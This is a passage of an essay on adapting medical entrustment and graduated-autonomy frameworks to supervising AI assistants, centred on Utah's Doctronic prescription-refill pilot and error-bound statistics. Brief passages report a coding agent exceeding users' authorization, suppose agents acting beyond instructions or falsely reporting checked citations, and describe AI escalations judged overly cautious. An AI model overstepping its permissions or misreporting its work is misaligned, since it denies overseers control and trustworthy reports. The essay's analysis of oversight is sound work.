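The authors added the section on risks to an earlier version of the framework because assessors often think about what a decision means for the learner and forget future patients. When assessors have too little evidence to fail a struggling trainee, they promote the trainee by default. A firm that has already paid for an AI assistant could develop the same habit, and a written list of what could go wrong for clients would make that harder.

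For each EPA, a trainee moves through five levels:

1. The trainee may watch but not act.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts alone, with a supervisor quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior learners.

Levels 2 and 3 roughly match the ACGME's direct and indirect supervision. A level applies to a person doing a particular task in a particular setting. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of a resident who reached level 4 for complicated births in a general hospital. After moving to a hospital that takes only the hardest cases, the resident may need to return to level 2 or 3 for a while.

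An AI assistant is at level 1 when it works on real cases but nobody uses its output. It is at level 5 when it directs other agents, as in the Florida Bar's example of an agent whose only task was to manage a calendar. With one instruction, a lawyer could put an AI assistant in charge of other agents before seeing it do the work alone, which a medical school would not do with a trainee.

### On-the-spot and standing decisions

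Some entrustment decisions cover one patient on one day. A supervisor might tell a resident to admit a patient and say that they will review the case together in the morning if the patient is stable. Other decisions are standing permissions, such as Ten Cate and Taylor's example, "from now on you may always see these patients on your own."

A standing decision works like a credential, so it needs more evidence. They recommend that a committee use several kinds, such as direct observation, discussion of cases and reports from colleagues. For most small EPAs, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions. In the discussions, the supervisor asks what the student knows and would do, what could go wrong, and how the student would handle an unusual case. An AI assistant can probably answer the last question well whether or not it would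 act that way, so a firm would learn more by giving it an unusual case to handle.

Any fixed number of observations is a rough guide. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of colonoscopy, where the usual rule was 140 supervised procedures before independence, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study succeeded 90% of the time. They have also seen committees make worse decisions because they calculated competence from the numbers.

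Collecting this evidence takes time. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* (Brunnquell, Al-Hallaq and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to EPAs for medical physicists, describes how two countries adopted them. In Canada, residents and supervisors reported better feedback but more work and administration. In the Netherlands, 30 training programs had switched by 2019, and training became three months shorter on average. Neither result shows whether patients were safer.

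AI tools make it easy to turn an on-the-spot decision into a standing one. A permission prompt covers one action, but if the user selects an option to stop being asked, they grant the agent standing permission based on that action and whatever they happen to remember. A firm could let any lawyer approve single actions but require a second person's approval and a record of results for standing permissions.

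### What supervisors look for

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, studied how supervisors judge whether a trainee is ready to work alone. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for a total of 216 hours, briefly interviewed 65 people, and then held 36 longer interviews based on video scenes. Supervisors considered four things about a trainee: knowledge and skill, awareness of limits, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. They also relied on cues in the trainee's language.

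Ten Cate and Chen combined that work with later studies, ten in all, and arrived at five grounds for entrustment:

- Capability is the ability to do the task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time.
- Reliability means conscientious, consistent and predictable work.
- Integrity means telling the truth and putting the patient's interests first.
- Humility means knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from feedback.
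- Agency is a proactive attitude, such as anticipating problems and volunteering information.

The first four grounds build on Kennedy and colleagues' list. Agency is newly listed as a separate ground, though several of the studies had already described it as part of other qualities.

These lists are good evidence of what supervisors care about, but weaker evidence of what makes a trainee safe. Ten Cate and Chen chose the ten studies they thought had contributed most to the field, including some that ten Cate had worked on, and most of the studies relied on interviews. Their synthesis did not test whether trainees with these qualities make fewer mistakes.

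In *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016) list four influences on the decision besides the trainee: the supervisor, the situation, the task, and the relationship between supervisor and trainee.

### How supervisors differ

Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years (*Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, 2026). The doctors typically watched every new trainee closely at first, whatever the trainee's credentials. One described a "gray zone" in which the decision to trust a trainee went back and forth until the trainee seemed ready.

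Supervisors with more clinical experience saw themselves as guides and included trainees in decisions. Less experienced supervisors tended to make cautious, checklist-style judgments. Fear of complaints also influenced their decisions. One supervisor explained the caution by saying that "it is my name and my career at stake."

The same resident could therefore get more freedom from one supervisor than from another, and this is probably true of an AI assistant too. A partner who signs court filings has reason to be as cautious as the stricter supervisor, while a colleague might let the assistant send letters the colleague hasn't read. A standing decision for the whole firm would reduce such differences, although it should leave each partner free to supervise more closely.

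A heavy workload can lead supervisors to trust juniors too much. Gin, Tsoi and colleagues asked 21 pediatric residents about times when a supervisor had trusted them too little, too much or about the right amount. Residents who felt over-trusted often said it happened when the supervisor was busy. Some rose to the challenge, but others felt alone and worried about patients' safety. An AI assistant is unlikely to report that it has been given too much freedom, so the firm should check whether it loosened supervision because the assistant's results were good or because supervisors had too much work.

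Supervisors also rely on different kinds of evidence. In a 2024 chapter, Gin and colleagues distinguish swift trust, based on first impressions, presumptive trust, based on credentials, and grounded trust, based on accumulated experience. For an AI assistant, an impressive demonstration supports swift trust, and the developer's test scores support presumptive trust. Grounded trust requires a record of the assistant's work on the firm's own cases.

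### When sign-off comes before readiness

Supervisors can formally entrust a task to a trainee before the trainee is able to do it. In informal polls at workshops in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked health educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without being fully confident that the trainee had met critical objectives. According to Gin and colleagues' chapter, many of the 329 who answered remembered doing so. People who attend workshops on entrustment may not be typical, but they take the subject seriously.

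This can happen even with a formal system, as it did at a hospital pharmacy service in South Australia. Its interns need at least ten documented observations at level 3 for each core EPA that applies to their work. In *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues surveyed 17 of the 21 interns three times during 2024 and spoke to 16 of them in groups. By the end of the year, the median intern felt ready for level 3 on every core EPA.

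In the discussions, though, some interns said sign-off had come too early. One had completed all ten observations for discharging patients with simple cases, in which the patient went home with one or two medicines. When the intern later had to discharge patients to nursing homes or other states, which was harder, they felt "nowhere near competent" to manage it. Another wanted closer supervision on a ward with more complex patients, but it was harder to get after sign-off. Interns also reported getting less feedback after reaching level 3.

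This is a small study of how interns felt, and it did not measure their errors. But the problem they described is partly one of sampling, which applies equally to AI. Suppose 5% of the debts a firm handles involve a complication, such as a partial payment. The chance that ten randomly chosen letters include no complicated debt is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There is therefore a 60% chance that ten sound letters would provide no evidence about the cases most likely to go wrong. A firm should set a separate number of sound letters required for each kind of case, and give permission only for the kinds it has tested.

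### Capability and reliability in an AI assistant

Capability is the easiest ground to apply to AI, because a firm can test an assistant on hundreds of cases in an afternoon without putting a patient or client at risk. A hospital can rarely do this with a resident. It is harder to know how far the results carry over to other tasks. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, warn that a model may pass an examination and still fail when it has to work with local protocols, incomplete information or an ambiguous account from a patient. *AI-PACE* (2026), a framework for teaching medical students about AI, gives a narrower example: language models summarize well but struggle to draw out qualitative meaning from patients' stories. A firm should therefore define an AI assistant's EPA more narrowly than it would a junior's.

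Reliability is separate from capability, since a system may be able to do a task but not do it every time. The gap between time horizons at 50% and 80% success, described earlier, is one measure of this. A firm can also measure consistency directly by giving the assistant the same case 20 times with small changes in wording. If the interest figure differs in two of the 20 letters, the assistant can do the calculation, but not yet reliably.

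Supervisors value conscientiousness in a trainee partly because it predicts how the trainee will do dull work that nobody watches. The closest equivalent in an AI assistant is completing every step of a long task. A reviewer can test this by asking the assistant to read 200 contracts and checking the log to see whether it opened all of them.

### Whether an AI assistant knows its limits

An AI assistant's awareness of its limits has two parts. One is calibration, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 will be correct.

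If an assistant's confidence is well calibrated, a supervisor can use it to decide which work to check. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 letters and is 99% confident that each of 900 is free of errors, but only 70% confident about each of the other 100. If it is well calibrated, about nine of the first group and 30 of the second contain an error. A solicitor who reads only the 100 doubtful letters will see about 30 of the 39 letters with errors. If the assistant made the same errors but was 99% confident in every letter, its confidence would not help the solicitor find them.

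Developers may unintentionally train models to sound sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so "I don't know" scores better. A firm comparing AI assistants could deduct points for wrong answers, basing the penalty on how much a wrong answer would harm a client.

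The other part is asking for help at the right time. Good calibration is not enough for this, because an agent may be rightly confident that it can delete a folder but fail to notice that the user never authorized the deletion. Anthropic's coding agent has exceeded its users' authorization in real use. It is still an open question how an agent can reliably tell when to pause for the user.

A firm can measure how well an assistant escalates by tracking what share of the cases that need a human it hands over, and what share of the routine cases it hands over as well. Suppose 20 cases in 1,000 need a solicitor. An assistant that escalates 18 of them, along with 49 routine ones, gives the solicitor 67 cases to review and misses two. An assistant that escalated everything would miss none, but it would save the solicitor no work.

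Trainees sometimes don't ask for help because they feel ashamed or don't want to burden a supervisor, as Ten Cate and Chen mention. Asking may also reduce a supervisor's confidence in them. One of the Saudi supervisors lost confidence in a fourth-year resident who asked what seemed a second-year question. An AI assistant has no such reputation to protect, but its developer may have customers who complain about interruptions, and could respond by making it ask less often. The escalation rate would then partly reflect a commercial choice, so a firm should measure that rate for itself.

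### Whether its reports are true

Supervisors who were not present depend on the trainee's account of what happened. According to ten Cate and Chen, they have more trust in trainees who volunteer their mistakes than in those who admit them only when asked.

An AI assistant's report on its own work comes from the same system as the work, so it can be wrong in the same ways. An assistant that invents a citation may also report that it has checked every citation. Whether such a report comes from deception or error, a supervisor deciding what to entrust can't use the assistant's own summary as the main evidence of how a task went.

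The doctors Kennedy and colleagues studied relied on language cues. A resident who hesitates or presents a case confusingly may well have missed something. Such cues are less reliable with an AI assistant, which can write fluently about work that failed. Its supervisor would do better to compare a sample of its reports with the underlying record. If the assistant reports that all the citations exist, for example, the supervisor can look them up and count how often such statements are true.

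### Why more initiative is not always better

Agency transfers least well to AI assistants of the five grounds. Ten Cate and Chen say it includes a willingness to act on problems outside one's strict responsibilities. A resident who notices another team's patient deteriorating and does something about it deserves more trust. But an AI agent that acts outside its instructions, for example by reading email when asked to manage a calendar, may do damage.

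Part of the difference is that a resident knows the hospital's customs and has a sense of which actions colleagues would welcome without being asked. A firm can still benefit from an assistant's initiative by letting it raise problems unasked but not act on them. For example, the firm would want its assistant to point out that a limitation period is about to expire, but not to issue the claim on its own.

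### A proposal for judging AI tools

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose using entrustment to decide what AI may do in the education of health professionals. Their examples include screening medical school applications and judging the quality of feedback. They would assess a tool on three characteristics, which match the ones Mayer and colleagues used for people: ability (competence to do the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale for AI.

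The three characteristics are not enough to make the decision. A passage quoted in *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* adds the context of use, the user's accountability, and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. This resembles the finding that a supervisor's decision depends on much more than the trainee.

Others have developed the idea further. *SCALES-AI* is a rubric that rates AI tools for teaching emergency medicine on an entrustment scale. Patil and colleagues instead rate the function a tool performs. Level 0 of their scale covers decisions that AI should not make without human review, such as grading or admissions. The scale then rises from clerical help at level 1 to support for high-stakes decisions at level 5, where they would require local testing, an audit trail and a right of appeal.

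Readers who know the trainee scale could misread Patil and colleagues' scale for AI functions. A trainee at level 5 needs so little supervision that he or she can supervise others, while an AI function at level 5 needs the most oversight of any that Patil and colleagues would permit. They rank functions by how much harm an unreviewed error could do, which is a sensible basis for deciding where to check. But their scale does not record how well a particular assistant has performed, so a firm would need both kinds of scale.

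All three are proposals, and the case for them rests mainly on the analogy with trainees, whose limits Patil and colleagues acknowledge.

### Can a tool have integrity or benevolence?

Software can clearly have ability, but it is less clear that a tool can be honest or mean well. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* argues against applying trust and trustworthiness to relations between people and AI. It also acknowledges counterarguments to the usual objection that AI lacks the right characteristics, namely that some people do experience trust in AI and that people also trust animals and institutions.

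Gin and colleagues (2024) argue that trust requires a belief in the other party's benevolence, or good intentions, as well as its ability and integrity. An investor who studies a company's ability and integrity and buys its shares in the hope of a profit can be betting on the company without trusting it. If AI assistants have no intentions, a law firm that relies on one may only be making a well-informed bet.

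One reply is to treat integrity and benevolence as properties of the developer. A developer can be open about a model's failures, and can design the model to serve users or to keep them paying. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people who list criteria for trustworthy AI have not explained why meeting those criteria makes a system, or the organizations behind it, trustworthy. A developer's character matters when a firm chooses a product, much as a medical school's reputation matters when a hospital hires. But it is poor evidence about the model's next piece of work, because an honest company can release a model that misreports what it did.

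The other reply treats integrity and benevolence as patterns in what the assistant does. Integrity means that its reports match the record, which a firm can check. Benevolence means that it serves the client when instructions don't cover a situation or interests conflict. To test this, a firm could ask the assistant to write to an imaginary client whose case the firm has damaged by missing a deadline, and see whether the draft tells the client about the missed deadline. It could also ask which research service to buy, and see whether the assistant favors its developer's product.

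The behavioral reading is more useful for a supervisor. Entrustment is a decision about a task, so a firm can make it well without settling whether its attitude toward the software counts as trust. But this reading leaves out motives, and a supervisor who believes that a resident cares about patients has a reason to expect decent conduct in situations nobody foresaw. A record of good behavior supports that expectation only for situations like those in the record. This is a reason to give an AI assistant narrower permission than a junior with equally good results.

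## Giving an AI assistant more freedom in stages

Graduated autonomy means reducing supervision in steps as evidence of competence builds up. Supervisors usually give a medical resident more freedom through many small decisions as they watch the resident work. With an AI assistant, an organization can write the steps down in advance, specifying how many cases a person will check, when checking will move from before the work takes effect to afterward, and what results permit the next step. Utah has done this for AI systems that prescribe medicine and has published much of the paperwork.

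Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces those rules also signs the agreement. The first clinical use of AI it authorized was prescription renewal, in a pilot with a company called Doctronic.

### How the refill pilot works

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's AI system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. It is not allowed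 to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a three-phase supervision plan. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
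| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts differ from this plan. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% as the share checked in phase two.

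The two ways of counting the first 250 were correct at different times. The signed agreement counts 250 patients overall. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. The office lists no change to phase two, so the signed requirement to review every decision for 1,000 patients appears to stand. The 10% figure fits phase three.

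Counting prescriptions separately for each drug group makes phase one a better test. Under the original rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been renewing common blood pressure or cholesterol pills. If 2% took anticoagulants, which can cause dangerous bleeding, physicians would have seen only about five such cases before the system began renewing those drugs on its own. The agreement sorts about 190 drugs into nine classes. If those classes are the groups, phase one now covers 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each class.

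However, the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients quickly come back for a second or third renewal. The 250 prescriptions in a group may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, and renewals for the same person are not independent tests.

The agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the scores needed to decide whether to promote the system.

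### The first five months

Doctronic's system went live in January 2026, and in May Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main percentages. The table applies them to a hypothetical 1,000 requests, but the real sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
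|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 65 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician judged the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician judged it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Doctronic then had a second physician review the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate to 97%. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the rate but not lower it. Suppose a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and wanted more information in 9% of them. Under a stricter rule that required both physicians to approve, the same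 AI system's agreement rate would then be 83% (596 of 720).

The 87 overly cautious escalations delayed patients somewhat but are a good sign in a new system. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" at this stage, TechTarget reports, and is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would weaken the evidence from phase one, because the physicians would have tested a more cautious system than the one given more freedom. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of a related problem she calls scope creep. After an organization has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than the system faced at first.

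About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. The company had rated the risk in each case where its system and a physician disagreed, and no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit. The office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

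About seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare described it as still in phase one. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the AI office's FAQ doesn't mention an extension or a move to phase two. Neither source shows that by December 2026 the system had begun renewing prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

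The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called on April 20 for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, have started a drug that interacts with the old one, or need a different dose. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

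The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data on agreement and escalation. In May, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter and request a joint meeting with the AI office (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026). The office has since set up a working group with the board.

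The state's reply is adequate for phase one if the reviewing physicians catch the system's mistakes. It doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when a patient may have swallowed the first pills before a physician reads the case. Retrospective review may be enough for many long-term medicines, because a few extra days of the wrong prescription do little harm. But a few days of an anticoagulant could harm someone who has just had a bleed.

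The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gives a better defense of the pilot in a May 6 memo that compares the AI with how renewals work in practice. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization. The memo also cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. A system that refuses too many renewals could therefore also harm people.

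But the memo concedes that this comparison does not fully justify the pilot. A pharmacist or emergency doctor usually talks to the patient in person, and may know them or be able to examine them. Doctronic's system relies on a text conversation and a dispensing record. It also handles long-term conditions, for which the full medical record matters most.

The AI office recommended encouraging patients to share that record or accept a free telehealth visit, but not requiring either. Requiring one would exclude some of the people with the least access to a doctor. For patients on three drugs that affect clotting, the memo also proposed extra questions about bleeding and a physician visit at about 90 days. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list, and the office has since done so. The memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring,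 but it proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, which is on the list. The board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier looks justified on this point.

Accountability is also less settled than the state suggests. The AI office's rules require a licensed physician's name on every prescription and preserve patients' right to sue. The office also says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But the state's licensing division has given providers a protection that an attending physician who answers for a resident doesn't have. In the signed agreement, it promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a provider merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI.

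The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. It argued that agreement rates between the AI and physicians do not show on their own that the system is safe. Researchers should also check whether it misses serious problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works less well for underserved patients.

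### Pilots with pass marks

Utah has set numerical targets for later pilots. Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, needs physicians to agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would have met neither target, even using the lenient count of 97%, though the two systems may not handle equally difficult cases.

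The AI system in Nolla Health's pilot has a harder task because it writes first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that assesses adults' acne from photographs and structured questions, then chooses among treatments the company approved in advance. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients. In the second, the system prescribes on its own for 500 patients while a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot runs until October 2027.

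The AI office's FAQ describes a stricter start and a slower schedule for pilots of this type. At first, two physicians independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly retrospective review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to refuse or escalate the case. The stage after weekly review is a monthly review of a sample of at least 10%.

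Nolla's first stage has fewer than half as many patients as Doctronic's, which is defensible because the likely harm is smaller. Nolla's app can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, whereas a refill system like Doctronic's can renew a drug that prevents strokes. A firm could likewise require fewer checked cases before an assistant sends appointment reminders than before it sends settlement offers.

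The rule on hard stops is also a useful addition to the agreement rate because it separates a few errors that must not happen from ordinary differences of opinion about treatment. If a critical failure or serious patient injury occurs during a pilot, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent automatic step, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

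Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but this is weaker than approval.

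### Why concordance is not safety

All of these pilots measure concordance, the share of cases in which an AI's decision matches a human reviewer's. It is easy to collect, and very low concordance would be a good reason to stop, but high concordance is as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 10 are unsafe. A physician who approves everything has 100% concordance with the AI, and all 10 unsafe prescriptions go out. A more careful physician stops eight of the 10 and also asks for a laboratory result in 30 safe cases. Concordance falls to 96.2%, but only two unsafe prescriptions go out. If the AI needed 98% concordance to be given more freedom, it would qualify under the first physician but not under the second, whose review was better.

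Doctronic's incentives are a problem in addition to inattentive reviewers. The physicians work with the company, which wants to reach the next phase, and a pass mark based on concordance gives it a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. The state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data and could go further by choosing the reviewers itself.

The AI and the physician can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. In the five-month results, physicians used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient who takes metformin for diabetes doesn't mention that they recently developed kidney disease. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success, although both would have stopped if they had seen a recent kidney test. To find errors like this, a reviewer needs information the AI didn't have,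 for example from the patient's full record or a phone call to the patient.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. This is fair evidence that the AI's decisions are not unusual, but the kinds of disagreement can still differ. Two physicians might disagree over whether to wait for a cholesterol test, while the AI and a physician disagree over a dangerous drug interaction. Rating the risk of each disagreement, as Doctronic has done, is more informative than counting them, though it still covers only the errors that a physician noticed.

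Patients' outcomes after a renewal would be better evidence than either measure. Doctronic has to report any harmful outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to an emergency room with a bleed may never think to tell the company that renewed the prescription. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed. The state could ask for follow-up calls to a random sample of patients after a month.

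### What a run of clean cases can prove

We assume for now that reviewers recognize every serious error and find none in the first 250 cases. Statisticians ask how high the true error rate could be before finding no errors would be surprising, which usually means it would happen less than 5% of the time.

If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest plausible error rate, called the 95% upper bound:

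(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 250 clean cases, the bound is 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%. With 1,250, the number in Doctronic's first two phases combined, it is 0.24%. The earlier estimate that 300 clean debt letters would put the error rate below about 1% came from the same rule.

The bound is higher when reviewers miss errors. If they catch 60% of serious errors, which is good by the standards of the audit experiments, they see only 0.6p errors per case, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × n). So 250 cases in which they find no serious errors are consistent with a serious error rate of 2%.

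| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 5% |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase one, as signed) | 1.2% | 2% |
| 600 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

The last row is for a system that makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases. To show that a system is this safe, reviewers need to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error, or 50,000 if they catch 60% of errors. Once Doctronic reaches phase three and physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals, the system would issue 300,000 to 600,000 prescriptions before they had checked 30,000. Reviewers can therefore collect most of the evidence about very rare errors only after the system has been given more freedom.

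These bounds are the worst rates compatible with the evidence, not the likely ones. A system that passes 250 cases may be nearly perfect, but a regulator can use the bound to decide whether the risk that it isn't is tolerable before approving the next phase. At the 1.2% bound, the 1,000 patients in phase two could receive 12 prescriptions with serious errors. That might be acceptable for acne cream, but probably not for anticoagulants.

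One serious error in 250 cases raises the upper bound on the serious error rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%, and two raise it to about 2.5%. If a company fixes the fault behind an error, excluding that error is reasonable only if the count of cases restarts from zero. Otherwise, a company could give any system a clean record by excluding its errors.

The same calculation applies to agreement targets. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases (98.4% agreement) even if its true disagreement rate were as high as 3.6%.

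Nolla's rule on hard stops has a weakness. The strength of the test depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop, not on how many used the app. If 5% of 300 patients should have triggered one, only 15 cases test whether the system stops when it should. Even with no misses in those 15, the system could still be missing up to 18% of hard stops. (This figure comes from the exact formula. The 3 ÷ n shortcut gives 20% because it is rough for such small numbers.) Testers can easily fix this by presenting the system with 1,000 imaginary patients who are pregnant or have severe acne, which would be hard for a hospital to do with a resident.

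The bound also depends on future cases resembling the ones physicians checked and on the system staying the same. Either condition can fail, for example when a company adds new drugs or updates the model.

To choose an acceptable error rate, Utah has to compare the AI with human doctors, and the state's AI office acknowledges in its memo that precise national data on how carefully doctors review refills are limited. Utah could collect its own data by mixing renewals that doctors handled alone into the cases its independent reviewers see, without telling the reviewers which are which. An AI that makes serious errors in 0.5% of renewals would be an improvement if doctors working through a queue make them in 1%, but worse if doctors make them in 0.1%.

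### A rule for promotion and demotion

Utah's plans describe the stages in detail but give less guidance on moving an AI back down. Weber and Taneja cover moving an agent both up and down in *The Digital Apprentice*. In their framework, an agent has a separate level for each skill, so it could send routine invoices on its own while a person still approves its contracts. At the lowest level, the agent only observes. It then produces drafts in isolation, then submits work for approval, and finally acts alone while software monitors the results.

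The rule for promotion relies on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that needed a human correction. The supervisor calculates it over a window, meaning a fixed number of outputs in a row. After the observation stage, which needs only a person's permission to end, the agent moves up when it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
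- If the organization has a reliable way to score quality automatically, enough of the outputs reach a minimum score.
- A named person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose a law firm measures an AI assistant's correction rate over windows of 100 letters and sets a limit of 5%. A solicitor corrects 12 letters in the first window, then nine, six and four in the next three. The latest rate, 4%, is below both the initial 12% and the limit, so the assistant qualifies for the next stage if any automatic scores are also good enough. A partner must still authorize the move.

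The agent drops to a lower level automatically, without authorization, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the system detects that its inputs have become too unlike past ones. To regain the higher level, it has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion because a mistaken promotion can hurt a client, while a mistaken demotion takes some of a supervisor's time. Automatic demotion also protects against a supervisor who is too busy to notice that results are getting worse, or reluctant to admit that the promotion was a mistake.

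The requirement for improvement is less suitable for AI. It is based on an apprentice who starts badly and gets better, but an AI assistant may be excellent from the first day. If a solicitor never corrects its letters, the assistant can never qualify, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An assistant whose true correction rate is always 2% would also appear, by chance, to have improved in about 40% of checks with windows of 100. A low rate over several windows would be better evidence than a falling one.

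Small windows also let some bad assistants pass. If an assistant's true correction rate is 8%, there is an 18% chance that a solicitor will correct five or fewer letters in a window of 100, which meets the 5% limit. Repeated checks give the assistant more chances to pass by luck. The rule also counts every correction equally, so a misplaced comma has the same effect as a wrong deadline. A firm that adopts the rule should keep a separate count of serious errors and use the 3 ÷ n bound to decide how many clean cases it needs.

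Automatic demotion is also harder at the highest level, where the agent acts alone and a person steps in only for exceptions, because there are few corrections to count. The firm has to keep checking a random sample of the agent's work, as Doctronic does in phase three, or demotion will rarely be triggered.

Weber and Taneja have not shown that their rule promotes agents safely, because their pilot tested only the quality of answers. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison. One AI model wrote answers and another scored them on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material about a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of producing answers. The pilot included no promotions or demotions, and it did not measure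 how often a promoted agent went on to make a serious mistake.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

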